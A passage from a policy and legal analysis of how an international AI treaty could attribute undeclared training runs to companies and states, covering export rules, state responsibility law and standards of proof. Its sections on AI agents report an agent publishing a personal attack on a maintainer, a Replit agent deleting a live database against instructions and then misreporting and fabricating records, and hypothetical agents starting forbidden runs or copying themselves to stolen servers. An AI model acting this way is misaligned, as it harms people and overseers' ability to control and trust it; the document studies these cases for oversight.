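| Job logs and internal approvals | The company | Which team started the run and who authorised it |

Any of these records could be false, so investigators need to compare them. A company could try to hide its role by opening an account in a shell company's name, but its engineers would still have to log in and its money would still have to reach the reseller. If the login times match the engineers' working hours and the payments come from the company's own bank account, the shell company's name matters much less.

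US export controls have begun to require some of these records, although their purpose is to limit China's access to American chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires recipients of certain chips to check their customers' identities to prevent unauthorised remote access. Companies applying for a licence under the rule must also list remote users who are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China, Russia or six other places. In May, the Commerce Department clarified that selling advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent requires a licence even if the buyer is outside China, so sellers must find out who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

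Remote access remained a gap. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the department had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could still rent the same chip in a third country.

On 19 November 2026, a new rule narrowed this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so companies cannot avoid it by adding a reseller. Data centres must investigate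 who owns their customers, and those that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold. The cluster in the sample case is more than 50 times as large. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the processing performance of data centres that share work over a network. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale.

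An AI treaty could borrow these provisions on indirect access, linked sites and later changes of use. But the rule would do little to expose the sample case if the company in State A had no connection to China or another listed country, because it applies based on who the customer is, not on the conduct a treaty would address. Any records given to a government would go to the US government rather than to a joint body.

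The word "knowledge" is another possible weakness, but a smaller one than it seems, because US export regulations define it to include awareness that something is highly probable. They also allow officials to infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids the facts, so a data centre owner can't escape the rule simply by refusing to ask who is behind a reseller. An owner whose customer supplies convincing false documents has a much better defence.

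### Agents whose operator nobody can identify

The people who run a small AI agent can be much harder to find. In February 2026, an agent built with the software OpenClaw proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting program. After the project rejected it, the agent researched the volunteer maintainer involved and published a personal attack under its assumed identity. The website AI Investigations, last reviewed in June 2026, lists the case as "attribution blocked" because nobody had reliably identified who deployed the agent. People also disagreed about whether the agent had acted on its own or a person had told it to write the post.

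AI Investigations treats the case as an example of structurally impossible attribution, which probably goes too far. The public record does not identify the operator, but investigators with legal powers could ask the website that hosted the post for its login records and ask the model's supplier which customer sent the relevant requests. Both routes could still fail. An operator can use a false identity and a borrowed internet connection, and someone who runs a public model on a home computer sends no requests to a supplier.

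Even an identified operator may be unable to show what an agent did. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite an instruction to make no changes. It then wrongly stated that nobody could restore the data, and it fabricated records. AI Investigations therefore advises investigators to check whether an agent could alter its own logs, and to treat its explanations as material to examine rather than as testimony. The paper reports no known standard for preserving an agent's working memory and the actions it took.

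Stopping an agent can destroy evidence. AI Investigations recommends first revoking the agent's passwords and access keys, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down only as a last resort. If the agent is dangerous, delaying to preserve evidence may be unacceptable. A treaty could reduce this conflict by requiring companies to store logs and the identity of the customer who started the agent where the agent can't reach them. This would help with agents on commercial services but not with those on private computers.

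An investigator who can't identify an operator should report that the operator is unknown rather than substitute a nationality. An agent on a server in State B might belong to someone in State A, and clues such as the language it writes in or the government whose opponents it attacks are as easy to fake as the propaganda at TV5Monde.

### What a report or a silence can show

Baker and colleagues suggest a simple way to tell whether a customer or the host was responsible for a violation. A cloud company or host government can probably detect a violation on its own chips or territory sooner than an international inspector can, so the treaty could require it to report violations. If it reports a customer, that would suggest the customer was responsible, while silence would suggest the host was involved. The same test could help distinguish a company acting alone from one with its government's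 support.

The test depends on how likely an innocent host is to notice the violation. If a guilty host always stays silent, then

strength of silence as evidence = 1 ÷ (share of innocent hosts that also stay silent).

A host's silence is strong evidence of involvement only if an innocent host would probably have noticed and reported the violation. Suppose investigators initially see a 20 percent chance that a host was involved. If 90 percent of innocent hosts would have noticed and reported the violation, silence is ten times as likely from a guilty host, and the chance of involvement rises to about 71 percent. If only 20 percent would have done so, it rises to 24 percent.

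Cloud companies often don't know what their customers are running, partly by design. Customers don't want the company to read their data, and a chip feature called Confidential Computing can hide their work from it. A government may know even less. Or it may have learned of a run from an intelligence source it is unwilling to expose, in which case its silence would show that it withheld information but not that it supported the run.

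A host that helped with a secret run could report its customer once discovery seemed likely, or accuse an innocent customer to protect the real one. A report is therefore much better evidence if it arrives in the first week, before anyone has asked questions, than if it arrives after inspectors have requested the logs. Hosts that fear being punished for not reporting might also report nearly every customer, leaving inspectors with thousands of useless reports.

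Baker and colleagues briefly raise the test as a possibility, and it works better for directing an investigation than for deciding guilt. A report should have to include contracts, logs and payment records that investigators can compare with evidence from other sources. If a host stays silent, investigators should ask what it knew. Breaking a clear duty to report would itself be a breach, as Iran's failure to cooperate was.

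### The data centre owner and the reseller in the sample case

The owner of the data centre in State B can't see what the customer is training, but it knows how many chips it has rented out. Performing 10²⁶ operations on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second takes at least 10¹¹ seconds of chip time, or about 27.8 million chip-hours. The cluster of 40,000 chips provides that many chip-hours in 29 days. A treaty could require owners to report any rental above this amount, whatever the customer says it is for.

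This would largely remove the excuse of ignorance. An owner that had reported nothing by day 29 would have broken a duty that depends only on its own records. Many reports would concern customers running finished models, so a report should lead to a question about the work rather than an accusation. The reseller might try to avoid the limit by splitting the rental among 50 invented customers with 800 chips each. The owner would still know that all 40,000 chips were working as one cluster, and the treaty should count them together.

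An honest report from the owner would lead only to the reseller in State C, because the owner has no contract with the company. The reseller's silence would be more suspicious than the owner's, because the reseller dealt with the company directly and received the money. But the reseller might have believed that the company was running a chatbot. Investigators could examine whether the reseller asked about the intended use, what the company answered, and whether the reseller ignored obvious warning signs, such as a new company with no products renting $173 million of computing time.

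If the reseller named the company in State A, investigators would need to rule out a false accusation. They could check whether the payments came from the company, whether its engineers' accounts had logged in to the cluster, and whether its own job logs covered the same 90 days. The reseller could forge its invoices much more easily than it could make the banks' and the data centre's records agree with them. If all the records matched, investigators would be able to identify the company and probably the team. They would then need internal approvals or witnesses to identify the managers who authorised the run.

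The test provides less evidence about the three governments. None of them lied when questioned, and possibly none of them knew about the run. But if the owner had sent its report to State B's government on day 29 and the government had not passed it on, a dated copy of the report would be better evidence against State B than anything on the chips.

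## When does a company's or an AI agent's act count as the state's?

Suppose investigators prove that the company in State A trained the undeclared model. They have a case against the company, but treaties bind states. To hold State A responsible, they must show either that international law treats the company's act as State A's or that State A breached its own duty.

The general rules come from the articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001 by the UN's International Law Commission, a panel of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international law. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments accept most of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything.

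By default, private conduct does not count as the state's. In its commentary on the articles, the commission rejects the idea that a state should answer for everyone linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. It does so to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

### Government bodies and companies with public powers

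Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's conduct. The International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001) interprets "organ" to include ministries, courts, armies and local police, however junior the official and even if the activity is commercial. A state is also responsible for what its regional governments do, even if its central government has no power to command them. In 1999, when Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, the International Court of Justice held that Arizona's governor had to respect the international obligations of the United States. A national government therefore couldn't excuse a missing AI declaration by blaming a provincial regulator.

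A body without official status can still count as a state organ if it depends completely on the state. This prevents a government from escaping responsibility by moving a secret AI laboratory into a shell company that it funds, staffs and fully controls.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that have public powers under national law. The commission gives the example of a railway company with its own police. Its officers' use of police powers counts as the state's act, but its ticket sales don't. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to private firms that a government hires for national cyber defence. In AI, the clearest case would be a private laboratory appointed by law to test models before release. If it issued a false certificate, that would be the state's act.

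A licence to train a model doesn't by itself make a government responsible for everything the company does. For conduct to count as the state's, the commission requires the law to authorise it specifically as an exercise of public authority, and permission under ordinary regulation isn't enough.

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its officials do in an official capacity, even if they exceed their powers or disobey orders. In the classic case, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, then took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means it gave them. Spain had explained in 1898 that without such a rule, a government could nearly always deny having given the order, and nobody could prove otherwise.

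If a researcher at a military laboratory trains a model ten times larger than her superiors approved, the training run still counts as the state's act. If she secretly uses the laboratory's chips to train a model for her own start-up, the answer is less clear, because she is acting for private gain but using chips she can access only because of her job.

### Private companies under a government's control

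Most AI companies are neither state organs nor holders of public powers, so the important rule is Article 8. It attributes private conduct to the state if the person or group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the wrongful conduct itself. If a ministry tells a company to carry out a particular secret run, that run is the state's act, even if the company is fully private.

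Control is harder to establish without such an instruction. The leading test comes from a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States over the contras, rebels who fought the Nicaraguan government in the 1980s. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for training, arming, equipping and financing them, but it did not treat the contras' own abuses as American acts. Malik and colleagues point out that, for the court, even organising the group, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the abuses. The court reasoned that the contras could have committed them without American control.

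The court applied the same test to the Srebrenica genocide of July 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. Serbia had supported those forces heavily and paid some of their officers' salaries, but the judges found that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings "without instructions from or effective control by" Serbia, the Mail & Guardian reported. The officers' dependence on Serbian money did not show that Serbia had made or directed the decision.

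In the Tadić case in 1999, the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia had used a looser test, based on whether a state had "overall control" of an organised armed group. A state has overall control if it supports the group and helps to plan and supervise its operations, even if it does not direct each one. The choice of test could decide a case in which a ministry pays half of an AI company's computing bill, has two officials on its board and approves its research plan each year. This might amount to overall control, but it would not be effective control of an undeclared run unless the ministry had also directed that run.

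Chen and Ying, who are Chinese, and Coco and Rotondo, who are European, agree in their report that effective control is the present legal test. Chen and Ying think that overall control might one day become a special rule for cyber operations, but that it is too early to say so. All four also agree that a state does not become responsible under Article 8 merely by funding hackers, giving them tools, sheltering them or tolerating what they do. The four are academics and don't speak for their governments, but their agreement suggests that negotiators could take the general rules as given and spend their time on what an AI treaty should add.

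According to *State responsibility*, a state-owned company is separate from the state unless it uses public powers or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. When Iran's national oil company seized some property, a tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because nobody had proved that the government had used its ownership to direct it. Even if a government wholly owned an AI company, investigators would want evidence such as board minutes showing that officials pushed through the run in question.

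When American agencies made their distillation accusations in September 2026, they alleged that the Chinese government was likely aware of what the companies were doing. If a treaty had banned distillation, awareness alone would not have made the companies' conduct count as China's, though it might have supported a claim that China had failed to stop them.

Under Article 11, a government can also take responsibility after the event if it acknowledges private conduct and clearly adopts it as its own. Praise is not enough, so a president who congratulates a company on a new model has not adopted the training run that produced it. Announcing that the run had been a national project would probably qualify. Chen and colleagues also mention a suggestion that a state might adopt a private cyber operation by using its own cyber capabilities to shield the operation from attempts to stop it.

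### The duty to prevent violations

In November 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy and for not ending the seizure. Once Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States, the occupation itself became Iran's act under the reasoning that later became Article 11.

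Such duties require a standard of effort that lawyers call *due diligence*. The state must take reasonable measures against a violation it knows or should know about, but it does not have to guarantee success. The duty can continue after the violation. When gunmen killed members of a commission marking the Greek-Albanian border in 1923, jurists advising the League of Nations said that a state was responsible if it had neglected reasonable measures to prevent such a crime or to pursue and arrest the criminals.

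The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007) announces that Serbia broke its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and its duty to cooperate with the war crimes tribunal. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and knew enough to see a serious risk, but it could not show that it had done anything to stop them. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) notes that this was the first case in which one country sued another under the Genocide Convention.

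This route avoids the question of control, but it has drawbacks for the victim. The court ordered no financial compensation because nobody had shown that Serbian action would have prevented the killings. It also limited its reasoning to the Genocide Convention, so an AI treaty would need its own duty to prevent.

Customary law places a more general duty on states not to knowingly allow their territory to be used against other states' rights. In 1949 the court held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. The court did not decide who had laid the mines, but Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. This duty would be useful when nobody can identify the person behind an AI agent.

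But states disagree about how far this duty extends to online harm. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the commission's separate work on cross-border harm covers harm with physical consequences, which might exclude stolen data or a disabled website. It also cites the legal scholar Talita Dias, who found that most states with a public position on the question apply due diligence to online harm.

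Here, too, Chen and colleagues' two teams come closest to disagreeing about a state's duties. The European team believes that a state must at least stop an ongoing wrongful cyber operation that comes from or passes through its infrastructure. The Chinese team does not reject that duty, but it stresses a 2015 UN report under which an operation's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and infers that the accuser must supply the evidence. The teams otherwise disagree mostly about what evidence an accusing state needs and how it may obtain it. A treaty clause that spelled out the host's duties would spare both sides an argument about customary law.

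Such a clause should list some measures, because governments can interpret "reasonable" loosely. For AI, these might include registering large clusters, requiring data centre owners to report large rentals, answering other members' warnings within a few days, and having legal power to suspend a run. Without the list, a government could learn as little as possible about its AI companies and then claim it had no reason to act. The words "should have known" limit this tactic, but investigators would have to argue about what a careful government would have noticed, which is much harder than proving that a register is missing.

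### How a treaty can set a stricter rule

The general rules apply only where states have not agreed on something else. Article 55 lets a treaty set its own rule of responsibility, and the exact wording determines what an accuser has to prove. Here are five ways to write a rule about large training runs:

| Treaty wording | What an accuser must prove | Is the government's ignorance a defence? |
|---|---|---|
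| No party may carry out such a run | The run was the state's own act under the general rules | In practice often, because a government can hardly have directed a private run it knew nothing about |
| Each party must take reasonable measures to prevent such runs | The government knew or should have known, and did too little | Only if it could not reasonably have known |
| Each party must ban such runs in its own law and enforce the ban | The law is missing, or the government does not enforce it | Not for a missing law |
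| Each party must declare every such run | The run took place and the party did not declare it | No, unless the treaty says otherwise |
| Each party is responsible for such runs by its companies or on its territory | The run took place and had one of these links | No |

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids states to do. The law must also cover the state's citizens abroad. If a private group secretly makes sarin, that alone does not put its government in breach of the treaty, but failing to pass the law does.

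An accuser can check whether such a law exists by reading the statute book, without satellites or inspectors. But some members still have incomplete laws decades after the convention took effect, and a government can pass a law and never enforce it. The convention's rule on conduct abroad covers only individuals. The same rule in an AI treaty would cover engineers who are citizens of State A and train a model in State B, but not necessarily their employer.

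Space law goes further. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty lets companies operate in space, but states bear international responsibility for their "national activities" there, including private ones, which they must authorise and continually supervise. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which originally wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in.

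China relied on this rule in December 2021, when it cited Article VI in a complaint to the United Nations that satellites belonging to the American company SpaceX had twice come dangerously close to the Chinese space station. China didn't have to allege that the US government controlled SpaceX. The United States replied that there had been no significant probability of a collision, so the two governments argued about what the satellites had done, not about whether the United States was responsible for them.

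Under an equivalent clause for AI, investigators would have to connect the run to a company or a place, but would not have to prove that the government ordered it, which is the hardest part of an accuser's case. Governments would also have a strong reason to supervise their companies beforehand, because they could no longer benefit from a company's violation while denying any part in it. The United States and China have both accepted this principle for space, so it would be harder for either to dismiss it as unthinkable for AI.

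They would still have serious reasons to refuse it for AI:

- Space launches are few, visible and easy to license in advance. A government may not know that a training run is happening, particularly if the data centre serves foreign customers and can't see their work.
- The burden would fall mainly on the states with the most AI companies and data centres. A country that hosts chips for others might decide that the rent isn't worth the risk.
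- A company's misconduct could become a dispute between governments. A state that is responsible for a violation may face countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may use to make it comply.
- To protect itself, a government might monitor companies and their customers far more closely than the treaty needs.

Strict responsibility could also discourage a government from reporting a violation it discovers by one of its own companies, because the report would admit a breach by the state itself. The treaty could reduce this problem by limiting the consequences for a state that reports promptly, stops the run and hands over the records.

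"National activities" is also vague. The Outer Space Treaty does not define the term, so in a case involving three countries, each could say that the activity belonged to another. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects is clearer. It makes a state liable if that state launches an object, pays another to launch it, or provides the territory or facility, and more than one state can be liable for the same object. An AI clause should name both the company's home state and the state that hosts the chips.

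The best compromise is probably to hold states strictly responsible only for very large runs and require due diligence for everything smaller. Few companies can assemble 40,000 chips, so a government can reasonably ask all of them what they are doing, but it can't ask everyone who has eight chips or a downloaded model.

### When no person chose the act

Suppose a defence ministry's AI agent, assigned to improve a model, rents chips abroad and starts a forbidden training run that no official asked for. Malik and colleagues argue that this falls under Article 4 rather than Article 8. A military unit that fields an autonomous system is a state organ, so it doesn't matter who or what carried out the particular action. Asking whether the state had effective control of its own system would only make the case harder to prove.

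The commission's commentary says that a state can't act by itself, so people must have done something, or failed to do something, before there is any conduct to attribute to the state. Some lawyers conclude from this that present law does not cover an AI agent's independent acts. *Treaty-Following AI* replies that the requirement is easy to meet, because people still choose, configure and deploy the agent. This is the better reading. If a navy's missile malfunctions and hits a foreign ship, the navy still launched the missile, even though nobody chose that target. State responsibility also doesn't generally require intent, whereas a person's criminal guilt usually depends on what they intended, knew or should have known.

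Intent can still matter if the treaty makes it part of the rule. A ban on "knowingly" exceeding a compute limit would let a government argue that its AI agent knew but no official did. Drafters who want to cover AI agents should leave out "knowingly".

An agent that exceeds its instructions poses the same problem as the officers did in the Caire case. If it uses the ministry's accounts and money, the ministry should answer for the agent's acts, even if an official told it to stay within the law. The case for attributing those acts to the ministry is weaker if the agent copies itself to stolen servers and is still active there months later, no longer connected to the ministry's work. Even then, the ministry could be responsible for deploying the agent without adequate safeguards.

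Governments might try to avoid responsibility for an AI agent's acts by hiring a company to run it. Under Article 8, a state that gives a private contractor lawful instructions is not normally responsible if the contractor carries them out unlawfully. A state could therefore be responsible for what an agent does when a ministry runs it, but not when a contractor runs the same agent on the same task. A treaty should treat any agent working for a government as the government's own, whoever operates it.

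*Treaty-Following AI* advises against making AI agents legal persons. International law doesn't generally give even companies that status, and legal personhood would separate an agent from the state that uses it. The article instead favours treating an agent's acts as the state's own, partly because the agent can't run without the state's computing power and the state can switch it off.

A state's ability to switch off a private AI agent is a poor test of whether the agent's acts count as the state's. A government can usually cut the power to any data centre on its territory, so this test would make it responsible for every agent there and largely displace the effective control test. The argument was made about agents that states deploy, where it is safer but, given Article 4, hardly necessary.

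The gap is larger for private agents. When OpenAI's model got into the Australian government service, the company's nationality alone did not make the intrusion an act of the United States. To hold the United States responsible, Australia would have had to show that it had a duty to prevent the intrusion, knew or should have known of the risk, and did too little. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could agree to accept responsibility for violations by any AI agent that operates from their territory. This would be especially useful when the operator is unknown, because Article 8 can't apply until someone has identified the actors and their link to a state.

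But the phrase "from their territory" needs a definition. An agent's operator might be in one country while its model runs in another and the passwords it stole are stored on a server in a third. The location of the chips running the model is probably the most practical choice, since the host state can switch them off.

### States A, B and C under each rule

On the facts so far, the company acted alone and none of the three governments knew about the run. The table lists the additional facts that would make each state responsible.

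| Rule | State A, home of the company | State B, host of the chips | State C, home of the reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | A ministry's laboratory trained the model | A ministry owned the data centre and took part in the run | A government agency acted as the reseller and took part in the run |
| Public powers (Article 5) | The law gave the company a public task, and the run was part of it | The law gave the owner the job of checking large runs, and it falsely cleared this one | The law gave the reseller the job of checking customers, and it falsely cleared the company |
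| Excess of authority (Article 7) | The laboratory ignored a limit set by its minister | The owner ignored the official rules for checking runs | The reseller ignored the official rules for checking customers |
| Instruction, direction or control (Article 8) | Officials ordered or directed this run | Officials told the owner to host and hide it | Officials told the reseller to conceal the customer |
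| Later adoption (Article 11) | The government declared the run its own project | The government took over the run and continued it | The government publicly accepted the concealment as its own act |
| Failure to prevent, if the treaty requires prevention | The government ignored an engineer's warning | The government ignored the owner's report on day 29 | The government had no law for checking resellers |

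A fact in the table may prove only part of the case. If State B's government owns the data centre, renting out the chips is State B's act, but the training is still the company's. Investigators would have to show that the government took part in the training, or that the rental broke a separate rule.

Without any of these additional facts, the general rules do not make the company's run the act of State A, B or C. But the treaty in the sample case, besides forbidding states to carry out undeclared runs, requires each party to declare runs on its territory and runs by its companies. On a strict reading, State B broke the treaty by not declaring a run on its territory, and State A broke it by not declaring a run by one of its companies. On that reading, investigators don't need to show that either government controlled the company.

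State A and State B would answer that nobody can declare a run they don't know about. That is a fair argument for milder consequences, but a weak argument that they complied. If ignorance were an excuse, governments would benefit from never asking. The drafters could settle the matter by adding "whether or not the party knew of the run" to the duty, and by setting milder consequences for a government that had looked carefully and was deceived.

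State C is the least likely of the three to be held responsible, although its reseller hid the connection between the other two countries. The run took place outside State C's territory, and the reseller supplied the chips but did not train the model. To make State C responsible for its part, the treaty would have to extend the duty to declare to companies that rent out computing power for a run, or require members to regulate those companies.

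## How much proof is enough, and how should evidence be combined?

Investigators who know what they have to prove against States A, B and C also need to know how sure they have to be. General international law offers little guidance. Chen and colleagues point out that the International Law Commission left evidence out of its articles on state responsibility, and that international courts share no standard of proof. An AI treaty would therefore need to set its own standard.

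### What courts and fact-finders require

According to Chen and colleagues, scholars usually distinguish four standards of proof. The table also includes "reasonable grounds to believe", which UN and OPCW investigators have used.

| Standard | What the evidence must do |
|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Leave no room for rational doubt |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Show that the claim is highly probable |
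| Preponderance of evidence | Outweigh the evidence on the other side |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Give a careful person a sound basis for the conclusion, even if others remain possible |
| Prima facie evidence | Support the claim unless the other side rebuts it |

The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for the most serious charges. On 19 November 2026 it held Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Becker and Trapp (2026), in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*, note that the Court had never before held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), explains that the judges kept the "fully conclusive" standard, which he considers indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable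 doubt.

The Court has a separate rule for inferring intent from a pattern of behaviour. Martin's *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (2026) explains that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the pattern, unless the accuser convincingly demonstrates a general plan. Bosnia met these requirements only for Srebrenica, and Croatia did not meet them at all. Six months before the Myanmar judgment, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) described the requirements as structurally designed to make genocide findings rare.

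In *The Only Reasonable Inference*, Klamberg (2026) reports that the judges agreed on one clarification, which is that a state can have other aims, such as driving people out, and still intend genocide. He wants courts to ask whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation would rule out the charge. AI investigators could ask the same questions. If the company in the sample case says its chips were serving customers, investigators should check whether the customers existed, and then whether serving them left too little capacity for the training run.

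In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the judges of the International Court of Justice also had to decide how far to trust other people's investigations. According to EJIL: Talk!, they treated a UN fact-finding mission's findings with some caution because it had used the "reasonable grounds" standard, but they found its methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to another UN body that had collected evidence to the criminal standard. A joint body could therefore report on reasonable grounds and still be useful to a stricter court, provided that it collects and keeps its evidence as if for that court. Like the judges, it could also discuss the weight of witnesses and UN reports before examining the facts, which makes it harder to trust a source merely because it supports the expected answer.

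Even very strong proof may not persuade the accused. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment". The standard of proof matters more to third countries, which have to decide whether to support a penalty.

The Court requires more certainty for more serious charges. For cyber operations, Chen and colleagues describe a sliding scale in which the proof required rises with the severity of the planned response. This would suit an AI treaty better, because governments know whether they are about to ask a question or cut off a country's chip supply, even when investigators may not know whether an undeclared run was a clerical mistake or the start of a weapons programme. Tying the standard to the charge alone would also make the most dangerous violations the hardest to act on.

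### Who has to prove it

In court, the accuser, called the applicant, must prove every element of its claim, and the respondent need not prove anything, as the online journal Just Security explained during the Myanmar case. The applicant loses if it produces no evidence, but it doesn't automatically win if the respondent produces none, because the judges still have to decide whether the applicant's evidence is good enough.

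Outside court, it is less settled who bears the burden of proof. In Chen and colleagues' paper, the Chinese team would place it on the accusing state in any dispute between two governments. The European team expects accusers to substantiate their claims, but applies the burden of proof in its technical sense only to courts and similar bodies. Some writers would reverse the burden for cyber attacks, because the state that hosts the infrastructure has easier access to the facts. Neither team finds such a reversal in current law.

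The Corfu Channel case, the 1949 dispute over mines in Albanian waters, offers a middle course. The International Court of Justice rejected Britain's claim that Albania had colluded in laying the mines, because such a grave charge required more certainty, but it found that Albania had known about them. The Court held that a state's exclusive control of its territory does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control may make direct proof impossible, the victim state is entitled to "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. The judges inferred Albania's knowledge from its close watch on the channel and from experts' conclusion that coastal lookouts would have noticed the minelaying.

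State B controls its data centre much as Albania controlled its coast. If State B kept inspectors out, the inspectors could use electricity records, satellite images and the reseller's bills as evidence. They would still have to explain why that evidence indicates training rather than some other heavy use of the chips.

Reversing the burden would be unfair partly because proving that nothing happened is so hard. One authentic training log can prove a breach, but proof of compliance has to cover every chip, including any that inspectors don't know about. The IAEA distinguishes between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete, and Baker and colleagues built their four claims from that distinction. Inspectors can check correctness by examining what a state declared, but to check completeness they have to search for what it left out.

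The more likely a search was to find a violation, the more an unsuccessful search should reduce suspicion. If there is a 2 percent chance that a state is hiding a cluster, and inspectors would find a hidden cluster 30 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1.4 percent. If they would find it 90 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.2 percent. No search brings it to zero, so inspectors should report how thoroughly they searched instead of certifying innocence. Treaty drafters can leave the burden of proof with the accuser and still require each state to keep and produce the records that would settle the question.

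### Should accusers show their evidence?

Governments often accuse one another without going to court. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr (2020) accepts that the decision to accuse publicly is partly political, since a government can identify an attacker and stay silent. But she argues that once a government accuses another state, international law should require it to give enough evidence for other governments, companies and researchers to cross-check or corroborate the claim. She does not list specific documents that it must provide.

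She has reasons beyond fairness to the accused. States can't develop rules for behaviour in cyberspace without a reliable account of how they behave there, and unsupported accusations don't provide one. Careful and open accusations may also deter attacks, help victims defend themselves and reduce the risk of conflict.

The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have resisted such a legal standard. Chen and colleagues found no national position paper that treats disclosure as a legal duty, although Russia has said that governments should not publicly blame a state without technical evidence. Germany favours some openness because it makes accusations more widely accepted. The Chinese team warns that an accusation without published evidence is more likely to be wrong and may lead to unjustified countermeasures.

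Intelligence agencies have a serious objection to disclosure, because releasing the evidence that proves one violation may leave the accuser unable to detect the next. A government that publishes an intercepted message tells the sender which channel is insecure, and one that describes a meeting may reveal who in the room was an informant.

Eichensehr's standard meets part of this objection because it doesn't require a government to publish everything. An accuser could name a data centre and the dates of a training run, and let others check the claim against their own satellite images. The American distillation advisory of September 2026 gave outsiders much less to check. But her standard would be harder to meet for AI than for cyber attacks, because security companies around the world can examine the same malware, while the records of a training run may exist in only a few buildings.

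### Evidence that has to stay secret

Secret evidence is safest when used as a lead. An intelligence agency tells inspectors where to look, and the finding relies on the evidence they collect themselves. American satellite photographs directed inspectors to suspected waste sites in North Korea in this way. The weakness of this approach is that a state can refuse to let inspectors in, as North Korea did.

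If secret material has to serve as evidence, a few vetted investigators from different countries could examine the original and publish how heavily they relied on it. A vetted lawyer could challenge it on behalf of the accused state, as special advocates do for the excluded party in some British national security cases. The lawyer couldn't freely discuss the material with the accused state, so might miss an innocent explanation that the state's engineers would recognise.

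An agency could also publish a hash of its evidence immediately and the evidence itself years later, once the source is safe. The hash would prove that nobody had changed the file since the accusation, but not that the file was genuine.

Drafters should add a limit, such as forbidding any finding of breach that depends mainly on evidence the accused state can't see. The European Court of Human Rights is similarly wary of convictions that depend mainly on witnesses the defendant can't question, though it allows exceptions. The limit would let some violators escape, but third countries would have more reason to trust the remaining findings.

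Some evidence will be illegally obtained as well as secret, such as logs that an agency stole from State B's data centre. In the Corfu Channel case, the British navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission. The Court condemned the operation but used the mines as evidence. Chen and colleagues' two teams disagree about whether a state may use such evidence outside court. The Chinese team argues from the principle of good faith that a state should not base public accusations or countermeasures on it. The European team would let the state rely on the evidence if its accusation is correct, but would hold it responsible for the illegal search. A joint body could avoid much of this dispute by using stolen logs only to decide where to inspect. In any case, it would have trouble showing that the thief hadn't altered them.

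### Combining uncertain tests

Suppose 2 percent of large clusters have a hidden breach. A test flags 90 percent of the clusters with a breach and 5 percent of those without one. Among 1,000 clusters, it will flag 18 of the 20 with a breach and 49 of the 980 without one. Although the test looks accurate, only 18 of the 67 flagged clusters, about 27 percent, have a breach.

Bayes' rule shows what further tests add:

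odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if there is a breach ÷ chance of this result if there is none).

A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. A 2 percent chance means odds of 1 to 49, so one positive result raises them to 18 to 49. A second raises them to 324 to 49, or about 87 percent, and a third to 5,832 to 49, or about 99 percent. A negative result after one positive brings the chance back down to about 4 percent, so investigators who report only their positive results can make a weak case look strong.

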